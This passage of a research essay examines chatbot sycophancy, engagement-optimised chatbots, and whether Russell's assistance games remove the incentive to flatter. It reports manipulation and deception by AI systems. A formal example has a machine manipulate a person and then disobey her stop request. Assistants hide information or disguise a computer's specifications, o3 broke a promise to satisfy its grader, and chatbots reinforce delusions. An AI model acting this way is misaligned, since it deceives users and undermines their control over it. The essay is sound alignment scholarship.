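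Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure attachment through behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Around 44 per cent did, and people were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after one conversation. However, people were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. Because the researchers asked everyone to talk to the chatbot every weekday, the study couldn't show who would have come back unprompted.

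The averages also hide differences between users. For 23 per cent of participants, enjoyment fell while distress at parting rose, a pattern the researchers regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. Four weeks with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

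*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that another four-week randomised trial, by Fang and colleagues, found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but their heavy use could be a cause of their loneliness or a result of it. Dependence is also hard to measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, existing scales did not match participants' own reports of being dependent.

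Researchers can better measure whether people return to a chatbot voluntarily by tracking their use after a trial ends. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks with either Replika, a companion chatbot, or word games, then monitored their continued use for another four weeks. To test flattery with this design, researchers would need to compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one.

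### Chatbots and delusions

Delusional thinking is the most serious change attributed to flattering chatbots. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can reinforce each other's statements. The user expresses an odd belief and the chatbot agrees. The user then states the belief more confidently, and the chatbot supports it more strongly because it adapts to the conversation so far. The researchers call the result an "echo chamber of one" and expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or whose illness makes it harder to test beliefs against reality.

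A simple formula shows why some people might be affected so much more than others. Suppose the first agreement raises a user's confidence by an amount a, and each later round adds a fraction g of the previous increase. The total increase approaches

$$\frac{a}{1-g}$$

The total is twice the first step when g is 0.5 and ten times the first step when g is 0.9. If g reaches 1, the increases never die away. Friends who disagree with the user would keep g low, so isolation would allow it to rise.

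The case evidence from Dohnány and colleagues consists of media reports of delusions, suicide and attempted homicide, and of patients whom two of them saw in British mental health clinics. These patients had used chatbots extensively while developing psychosis or mania. The researchers acknowledge that causes are difficult to infer from the media reports. Mania itself could lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night. They also simulated such conversations, which can show how the loop would work but not how often it happens to people.

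Controlled experiments on the general population offer limited support for the loop. The conviction that Cheng and colleagues measured fits its first step. But in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, with no significant difference between the flattering and neutral chatbots. That counts against steady escalation in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about delusions, because the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so beliefs had little chance to build up between sessions. An average over more than a thousand people could also miss a severe effect on one or two.

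Even if the hypothesis is right, the loop happens within conversations and needs no further training. It would become the failure Russell described if deluded users talked more or gave more approval, and developers then trained chatbots on that behavior.

### Chatbots built to keep people talking

Some developers have used people's continued attention as a reward, which makes their chatbots much more like recommender feeds. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early example. In one version, the reward for each reply depended on the total length of the conversation, with later replies receiving more. In another, the reward was how often users typed "ha" or "lol". The chatbots trained for laughter became extremely supportive and cheerful.

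Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on conversations from the app. The simplest version treated a reply as good if the user wrote back. At each turn, the app showed the user the highest-scoring of four draft replies. In tests, the approach increased average conversation length by up to about 70 per cent.

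In a 30-day test, the researchers compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one. Each group contained different new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a replacement reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so a developer who wants return visits can't simply reward long conversations. The advantage in return visits also widened over the month. Users may have been becoming attached, but a better product would produce the same pattern without changing its users. If 95 per cent of users stay from one day to the next with one chatbot and 96 per cent with another, the second has 11 per cent more users after ten days and 37 per cent more after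 thirty.

Irvine and colleagues measured time spent, return visits, star ratings and requests for replacement replies. They did not measure flattery, beliefs or well-being. Their results show that even a crude reward for attention works commercially, but not whether it works by changing people.

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* describes a much larger effort, on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the developers tested eight new versions of their social chatbot, each against its predecessor for seven days. Seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the chatbot and 19.4 per cent in how much its users used it. Some of the gains came from a new ability to generate pictures. Over the whole project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent.

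The training rewarded the model for one reply at a time, mainly according to how engaging paid annotators ranked each reply. Selection over a longer horizon came from the weekly tests and from training each new version on conversations with recent ones. Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of selection in simulated feeds. It also helped the developers correct some excesses. The twelfth version won 70.7 per cent of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but engagement among its active users fell by 2.9 per cent, and the developers cut back its heavy use of emojis.

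These tests couldn't have detected a lasting change in users. If months of cheerful conversation had made everyone fonder of cheerful replies, the people testing the old version and those testing the new one would have changed equally. Comparing long-standing users with newcomers wouldn't reveal a change either, because the people who stay are mostly those who liked the chatbot from the start. To detect one, Meta would have to keep a random group of users on a less engaging version for months, then ask that group and other users to rate the same replies.

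## The case that uncertainty about preferences removes the incentive to flatter

Meta, Chai and most of the other developers described so far rewarded their systems for people's reactions, such as another message, a heart or a high ranking. Russell's remedy is to stop using reactions as the reward and to treat them as evidence of what people want. *Human Compatible* sets out three principles for such a machine, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, take as the starting point for a mathematical treatment:

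- The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
- What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here means what people want for their future, rather than what pleases them at the moment. A woman who asks a chatbot about her first novel may enjoy praise but care far more about finding a publisher. A machine that follows the first principle has to weigh the praise and the publisher as she would.

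### A game with one shared goal

Russell and three co-authors had already put the idea into mathematical form before the book appeared. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what researchers now call an assistance game. Its two players are a human and a robot, and a hidden parameter θ describes what the human wants. Chance picks θ at the start. The human sees it and the robot doesn't, though both know how likely each value was. In every round both players act, each sees what the other did, and both earn the same reward:

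$$r_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$$

Here, s is the current situation, and a^H and a^R are the human's and the robot's actions. The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so a compliment from the human does not in itself increase that payoff.

The paper illustrates the shared goal with a robot that watches someone in the morning and can infer that the person wants coffee. If the robot copied the person's goals, it would want coffee for itself, but its job is to get coffee for the person.

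The robot learns about θ by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. After the human takes action a, the robot's new belief is

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The term P(a | θ) is the *human model*, the machine's assumptions about how a person with preferences θ will behave. RLHF also has a human model, the Bradley-Terry formula, although people rarely call it that.

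The human has a reason to teach the robot because the two players share a goal. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.54, she slightly prefers paperclips. Her best action in isolation is to make two paperclips, worth 1.08, but the robot will then probably make 90 more, worth 48.6. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.08 less, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 1.4 more.

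People can teach a robot even by doing nothing. In a small cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient that might mislead the robot about which dish she wants. Benavoli and colleagues prove for their own version of the game that the human gains nothing by lying. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that this need not hold when a machine serves several people, since each may gain by misrepresenting their wishes.

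### What the goal does and what uncertainty does

Popular accounts tend to blur what Russell's remedy changes. The Future of Life Institute, for example, describes the robot's only purpose as being "to make the person happy", which a flattering chatbot could claim to do. In the assistance game, the goal is what the person wants, which may or may not include feeling pleased with the machine.

The difference shows in what each machine maximises when it picks an answer y:

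$$\text{approval:}\;\; \max_y\, P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid y) \qquad\qquad \text{assistance:}\;\; \max_y \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \text{evidence})\, R(y;\theta)$$

The thumbs-up is the target in the first expression. In the second, it serves only as evidence, so it can change the machine's estimate of what the person wants but can't add to the score.

Uncertainty is a separate ingredient, and a developer could add it to either machine:

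| Goal | Certain | Uncertain and able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Gives the answer it expects people to like | Tries different compliments to find out which ones work |
| What the person wants | Gives the answer it expects to help, and ignores complaints | Asks, watches and revises its answer |

Uncertainty alone makes an approval-seeking machine worse. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, for example, learning about users helped the chatbots target their flattery. A machine that aims to satisfy a person's preferences, and knows exactly what they are, has no incentive to flatter. Changing the machine's goal therefore does more than uncertainty to remove that incentive.

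Uncertainty makes the machine correctable. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to send an angry email. The chatbot estimates a 60 per cent chance that sending it is worth 5 points to the user and a 40 per cent chance that it costs him 5. Sending it at once is worth 1 point on average. Showing him the draft first is worth 3 if he always decides correctly, because he stops the bad emails. If he decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth

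$$0.6 \times 5\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 5\,e = 3 - 5e$$

so asking is still better as long as he errs less than 40 per cent of the time. But if the chatbot is certain that sending is worth 5 points, asking is worth only 5(1 − e), and any chance of a mistake becomes a reason not to ask.

Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot always stays under supervision if the human is perfectly rational, but if the human sometimes errs, it does so only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. However, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that making a robot more uncertain than it needs to be lowers the value of its help, just as a chatbot would be safe but useless if it checked every small edit with its user.

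A machine can be unsure what a user wants without being unsure about the world. If it doesn't know whether a user wants a blunt answer or a gentle one, it still has no reason to agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

### A thumbs-up as evidence

Suppose a chatbot treats approval as evidence of what users prefer. People ask it about their business plans, and its answer helps half of them, whether the answer is candid or flattering. The two kinds of answer differ in which users give them a thumbs-up.

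| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from people it helped | 80% | 90% |
| Thumbs-up from people it didn't help | 30% | 85% |
| Thumbs-up overall | 55% | 87.5% |
| Probability that it helped, after a thumbs-up | 73% | 51% |
| Probability that it helped, after a thumbs-down | 22% | 40% |

The last two rows come from Bayes' rule. After a thumbs-up for the candid answer, for instance, the probability is

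$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

A machine that maximises approval will flatter, because flattery gets 87.5 per cent approval, against 55 per cent without it. A machine that aims to help, and has the right percentages in its model of humans, gains nothing from the extra 32.5 points. It can calculate that 27.5 of them come from people the answer didn't help. Nearly everyone gives flattery a thumbs-up, so getting one barely moves the machine's estimate from its initial 50 per cent.

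So far this machine is indifferent, because both answers help equally many people. Uncertainty can give it a positive reason to be candid. Suppose it can offer a second explanation, which is worth 5 points to someone the first answer didn't help and costs 5 points of wasted time to someone it did. The machine should offer it whenever it thinks the first answer probably failed, which in this example means after a thumbs-down. Averaged over all users, the offer is then worth

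$$5 \times 0.35 - 5 \times 0.10 = 1.25$$

points after candid answers, because 35 per cent of users are people who weren't helped and say so, and 10 per cent are people who were helped but grumble. After flattering answers the same policy is worth only 5 × 0.075 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.125 points. Flattery destroys nine tenths of the value of the feedback.

The advantage of candour depends on what people want. If the average user valued the pleasure of flattery at more than 1.125 points, the difference between those two figures, the machine ought to flatter. The first principle is meant to work this way, and that seems right for someone who shows a friend a poem mainly to hear something kind. The argument rules out flattery that wins approval without giving people anything they want.

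The case also depends on the human model. A developer could estimate the percentages in the table by contacting a sample of users months later and asking whether the business got its loan, but that requires a measure of help other than a thumbs-up. With a wrong human model, a machine can be worse than no machine. In the simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot that ignored that the person was still learning could do more harm than having no robot.

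Today's chatbots have something like a human model, though nobody designed it as one. *Social Priors* (2026) describes earlier work in which a chatbot's stated assumptions about a user predicted how sycophantic its reply would be. Changing the chatbot's internal representation of those assumptions changed the sycophancy, so the assumptions were part of the cause. In the paper's own test of 300 requests for advice, the original model assumed that the user was seeking validation in 27 per cent of cases. Versions of the model with different pictures of AI users did so in only 10 to 17 per cent. A better human model might therefore reduce flattery even in a chatbot not trained with an assistance game.

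### AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve only assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, is the most ambitious attempt so far. Its assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like.

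The building site is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. That allows more than 10^400 possible goals. The human sees the finished design as a transparent overlay, but the assistant sees only the human's actions. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either one does so incorrectly.

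The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It failed because an untrained assistant mostly puts blocks in the wrong place, so it learned early on to build nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more helpful, but the researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous, since an assistant could get more reward by stopping the human from building and placing the blocks itself.

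AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell, and another predicts what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, then simulates sequences of moves and scores them against the predicted house.

This approach requires a model of human behaviour good enough to train with. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that assumed people pursue their goal almost perfectly built far faster than real people and predicted their behaviour badly. Models that only imitated people predicted it well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning.

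They used that simulated human to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted what a human builder would do next, much as a coding assistant completes a line of code. The other went on to imitate an expert helper, as in the first stage of training a chatbot.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
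| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the better-trained imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others.

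Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because the reward depends on the true goal instead of on feedback. Their experiment doesn't test this. It included no assistant trained on approval, partly because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and nobody could say whether a step left deserves a higher rating than a step up. It also didn't test for sycophancy, and it is hard to see what would count as flattery in a game where the assistant can only walk, place blocks and remove them.

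A modified version of the game could provide the comparison. The simulated human would rate each house after seeing only its front. One assistant would train on those ratings, and another would train on the shared goal, using the ratings as evidence about that goal. If the argument is right, only the first should learn to neglect the back wall.

The researchers sketch how to apply the method to chatbots. A developer would collect written descriptions of tasks, have one language model play a person who wants one of them done, and have a second model decide at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had done it. Fooling the simulated person would earn the chatbot no reward, because the second model has the description. For programming, hidden tests could replace the second model, which would give the chatbot a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed. The chatbot would also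 have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation.

In both Minecraft and this sketch, the researchers know the true goal during training because they chose it. That is an advantage over thumbs-up ratings, but it shifts much of the difficulty to writing the task descriptions. "Fix this program" is easy to describe and check. It is harder to describe what a grieving person wants from a conversation, and a language model judging the result could favor agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some automatically written grading instructions did.

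### A guarantee for learning together

AssistanceZero succeeded in one game, but Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, prove a result about a whole class of games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In these games, the human and the assistant play T rounds. In round t, the human has a preference θ^(t) that only she can see and chooses an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward r between 0 and 1. At first they have no common language, so they must learn to understand each other as they play.

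The researchers measure success by "assistance regret", which compares the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, π_H for the human and π_A for the assistant, would have earned:

$$\text{regret} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

They give efficient learning methods for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so in the long run the pair can expect to earn at least about 63 per cent of the best possible total. The average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree on a code in advance, halving it takes about four times as many.

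The 63 per cent limit comes from the difficulty of choosing what to communicate. If a person can send only five different messages, the assistant can respond in at most five ways, and someone has to find the five responses that together suit the largest number of her possible preferences. For this kind of problem, no efficient method can guarantee a result more than 63 per cent as good as the best one, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false.

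The theorem makes two assumptions that matter for flattery. The first is that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect it. Preferences may still differ from round to round, as moods do. The researchers show that the guarantee fails if an opponent can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved. In a guessing game with three possible preferences and two messages, the players then score at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed policies. The guarantee also doesn't cover a person whose tastes shift under the assistant's influence, though such a person isn't an opponent of this kind.

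The second assumption is that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. A chatbot never sees how much its answer helped. If a developer used thumbs-ups as r, the same theorem would guarantee a good total of thumbs-ups, and the methods would learn to flatter whenever flattery got more thumbs-ups. The guarantee shows that two players with a shared goal can learn to cooperate efficiently, but it assumes that the reward measures that goal, which is the part of Russell's remedy that prevents flattery.

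This work is purely theoretical, so it contains no test for sycophancy. The case that an assistance game would stop a chatbot from flattering people still rests on the argument about incentives.

### OpenAI's written version

OpenAI has stated a similar aim. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. It also says that models should serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports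 that a new section explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

This resembles Russell's first and third principles, with instructions as the main evidence of people's preferences. The Spec also rejects approval as the goal. A passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

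An assistance game doesn't always lead to the behaviour the Spec asks for. In the angry email example, suppose the chatbot sees a 95 per cent chance that sending the email would leave the user 5 points worse off and a 5 per cent chance that it would leave him 5 points better off. It also expects him to decide wrongly one time in ten. Showing him the draft is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = −0.25 points, while not sending it is worth 0. The chatbot would overrule him unless it believed that he valued making the decision himself at more than a quarter of a point. Under the Spec, it should warn him and let him choose.

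The larger difference is that the Spec is a written aim and the assistance game is a training objective. The Spec changes a model only if developers use it, whether to write example answers or to instruct the raters or language model that will grade answers. When raters or a language model grade the answers, the reward is still a judge's approval. A judge who has read the Spec should mark down obvious flattery, but can still miss flattery that looks like good advice. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story, OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and said it was exploring new training methods to help them absorb its principles.

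*当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese technology report from 钛媒体, describes an experiment by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI on how a model behaves when its company's stated aim conflicts with its reward. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite contents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned that the leaders wanted the task finished but the grader rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although the task required editing it. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases it mostly did what the grader rewarded, against the leaders'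 wishes.

The test concerned a broken promise rather than flattery, and o3 is no longer a recent model. Still, the test supports the claim in *Institutional AI* (2026) that sycophancy "requires objective-level fixes rather than better instructions". That claim is probably too strong if it means that only a new kind of machine can fix sycophancy. Several Claude models almost never agreed inappropriately in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. Developers can also change an objective without adopting an assistance game, for example by penalizing agreement or by rewarding programs that pass hidden tests.

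## The case that uncertainty only moves the problem

In an assistance game, the machine's reward is what the person wants, so approval has no value in itself. But the machine has to infer what she wants from her ratings, requests and silences. Critics, including several of Russell's co-authors, argue that flattery, or something like it, can return here. A machine can misread the evidence, tamper with it, or keep things from a person for her own good. If it can also change what she wants, knowing her present wishes perfectly isn't enough to determine what it should aim for.

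### Ratings read with the wrong human model

In the earlier business-plan example, candid and flattering answers each helped half of the users. Candid answers got a thumbs-up from 80 per cent of the users they helped and 30 per cent of those they didn't.

Suppose the machine doesn't know that flattery inflates ratings, and applies the candid figures to every answer. If an answer helps a share h of users, this human model predicts

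$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = 0.8\,h + 0.3\,(1-h) = 0.3 + 0.5\,h$$

Candid answers get 55 per cent approval, from which the machine correctly infers that they help half of users (h = 0.5). Flattering answers get 87.5 per cent, but the model allows at most 80 per cent, even for an answer that helps everyone. Matching 87.5 per cent would require h = 1.15, which is impossible. The machine therefore picks the closest possible value, h = 1, concludes that flattery always helps, and flatters everybody, even though its objective places no value on approval.

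Starting out uncertain doesn't prevent this. Suppose the machine at first considers it equally likely that flattery helps half of its users or all of them. After 40 ratings, 35 of them thumbs-up, the odds in favour of "all" are

$$\left(\frac{0.80}{0.55}\right)^{35} \left(\frac{0.20}{0.45}\right)^{5} \approx 8{,}600$$

to one. More ratings only make the machine more confident. It also stops responding to complaints, and never offers a second explanation after a thumbs-down, because it is sure that its first answer helped.

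A defender of assistance games can reply that the mistake is detectable. Under the machine's model of the human, 1,000 ratings should include at most about 800 thumbs-ups, give or take 13, but they include 875. A machine that was also uncertain about that model would treat the excess as a sign that the model is wrong.

However, detecting the error doesn't show the developer how to correct it. An approval rate of 87.5 per cent fits the truth, which is that flattery helps half of the users, but it would fit equally well if flattery helped everyone and 87.5 per cent of them pressed the button. To choose between these explanations, the developer needs other evidence, such as whether the businesses got their loans, or an assumption about how people rate things.

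### Telling preferences from mistakes

Could a machine do without such assumptions if it watched people for long enough? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it could not. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. Her policy π, meaning what she does in every situation, is the result:

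$$p(R) = \pi$$

The machine can observe only π. For any R, some planner makes the equation true, since a planner can ignore R and simply produce her actual behaviour. A novelist who keeps asking for praise may want praise and be good at getting it, or she may want criticism and be bad at asking for it. The researchers assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help.

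Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. By this measure, three absurd accounts of the novelist do very well:

- She wants nothing, and behaves as she does anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
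- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails.

Each of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible account has to include where she makes mistakes and how large they are. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that sensible accounts are longer than the absurd ones, though they offer this as a conjecture, not a theorem.

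They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible account from its exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward the way p treats its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person who likes praise and pursues it competently behaves the same as a person who hates praise but always pursues it by mistake. The two descriptions are about equally long, because the second only reverses what the person wants and how they act on it.

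An appendix to the paper applies this to a case of human flattery. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one hand could beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the better hand. These aims are opposites in this round, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. In practice, people would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that they would interpret her play using many assumptions about other people's minds.

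The researchers call these *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and they can't come from observing behaviour alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree that a friend is acting against his own interests. A chatbot developer might assume that people judge business advice more accurately after hearing from the bank than in the minute after reading it, or might give more weight to what a user asks for when calm than when angry.

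The theorem therefore rules out a machine that learns what people want without any assumptions, which nobody is proposing to build. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. But the developer's choice of assumptions matters a great deal for flattery. The Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF treats people's errors as random, and random errors cancel out over many comparisons. If people consistently choose the flattering answer by mistake, a machine that uses this formula can only treat the mistake as a preference.

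AssistanceZero, the house-building assistant, avoided the problem because the researchers had chosen the house, so any misplaced block was a mistake by definition. When a user shows a chatbot her first novel, no one has specified the right response in advance, and she may not know herself whether she wants encouragement or an honest verdict. *When the AI closes a door it opens a window*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes this objection to assistance games in general, because they assume that the human knows the true reward function.

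### Manipulating a person and decoding the result

A machine can also change the evidence before it observes it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give an example in which an assistance-game machine gains by distorting what a person asks for. In plainer terms than the paper's, the person is equally likely to want the machine to stop, to do task A or to do task B. The machine first decides whether to manipulate her, then hears her request and acts.

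Without manipulation, she asks for what she wants. Manipulation makes her ask for A when she wants the machine to stop, for B when she wants A, and for the machine to stop when she wants B.

The machine's reward is her utility. She gets 0 if it stops, 1 if it does the task she wants and −1 if it does anything else. Manipulation adds a bonus of 1 whenever the machine does any task. The paper doesn't say where the bonus comes from, but it could be the pleasure of a compliment that also makes her think less clearly.

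A machine that leaves her alone and follows her requests earns 0 when she wants it to stop and 1 in the other two cases, an average of two thirds. A machine that manipulates her can reverse the shift, because it knows how manipulation affects her. When she asks it to stop, it does task B, which is what she really wants. Across the three cases it earns 0, 2 and 2, an average of four thirds. So the best policy is to manipulate her and then disobey her, and by her own preferences she is better off.

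This works only if the machine is right about how manipulation affects her. If manipulation actually shifts her requests the other way, the machine never does the task she wants. The table gives the average result for the original bonus and for a smaller one.

| What the machine does | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and obeys | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Manipulates and decodes correctly | 1.33 | 0.73 |
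| Manipulates and decodes wrongly | 0 | −0.60 |

Carey and Everitt give −2/3 as the result of decoding wrongly, but their published payoffs produce that figure only without the bonus. Either way, she would have been better off with a machine that obeyed her. With the smaller bonus, she would also have been better off if it had stopped immediately.

Uncertainty gives some protection here. If the machine assigns probability q to its own account of the shift and 1 − q to the opposite one, and the bonus is b, manipulation pays only when

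$$q > 1 - \frac{b}{2}$$

With a bonus of 0.1, the machine must be more than 95 per cent sure that it understands her for manipulation to be worthwhile, but with a bonus of 1, anything over 50 per cent is enough. So uncertainty about people's reactions discourages manipulation when the gain is small, but much less when it is large.

Carey and Everitt also prove a result that supports Russell. It applies to a machine that can reliably stop without doing harm, and that stops whenever stopping would be better for the person but doesn't simply stop every time. Whenever her judgement is impaired or she asks it to stop, the machine also can't rule out that stopping is best. Under these conditions, it has to keep her judgement intact and follow her requests to stop. The result doesn't apply to the decoding machine, because that machine is certain what her distorted request means.

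Whether an assistance game produces enough uncertainty of the right kind depends on its assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post that calls assistance games by their older name, CIRL, examines the common assumptions that the game is played once, the human is rational and feedback has no downside. Small changes to these assumptions can produce a machine that resists correction, although the post suggests that the remaining corrigibility may still protect against the worst outcomes.

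The angry email from earlier shows why the effort of giving feedback matters. Showing the user the draft was worth at most 2 points more than sending it at once. If reading the draft takes time and attention worth more than that to him, the machine sends the email without asking.

A more direct remedy would be to forbid manipulation. Carey and Everitt propose a machine that, while pursuing its goal, must leave the person able to judge when to stop it, obey her when she does, and make stopping harmless. But to check whether her judgement is sound, the machine needs to know what is good for her, which is what it was supposed to be learning. They acknowledge this and suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that argue to her for and against a plan.

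### Withholding information for the person's own good

Lang and colleagues showed that a software installer trained with RLHF can learn to hide error messages, because raters prefer a clean log. An assistance-game machine has the opposite incentive in a similar case. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that installs a program on a computer where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the program works and −2 if it doesn't.

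Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it, and she gets 0. With a log, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant shares her reward, so it turns the log on and shows her its failures.

Russell co-wrote the paper, but its main results are about when an assistant that shares a person's goals perfectly should keep information from her. The researchers call this *observation interference*. An action interferes if the person learns less from it than from another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons for such an assistant to interfere.

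A user asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Some of them won't work with her other software. The assistant has information about which ones, but it can't tell her and can only remove versions from the list. The best it can do is hide the incompatible ones, so that whatever she picks will work.

A user is choosing between two computers for a job, and an assistant is trying to learn what she prefers. She cares a lot whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about which company made the processors. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the minor preference. The assistant therefore makes one of them look like a graphics machine and watches which one she chooses. It can use what it learned about her preferences when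 it later has to choose a computer for her.

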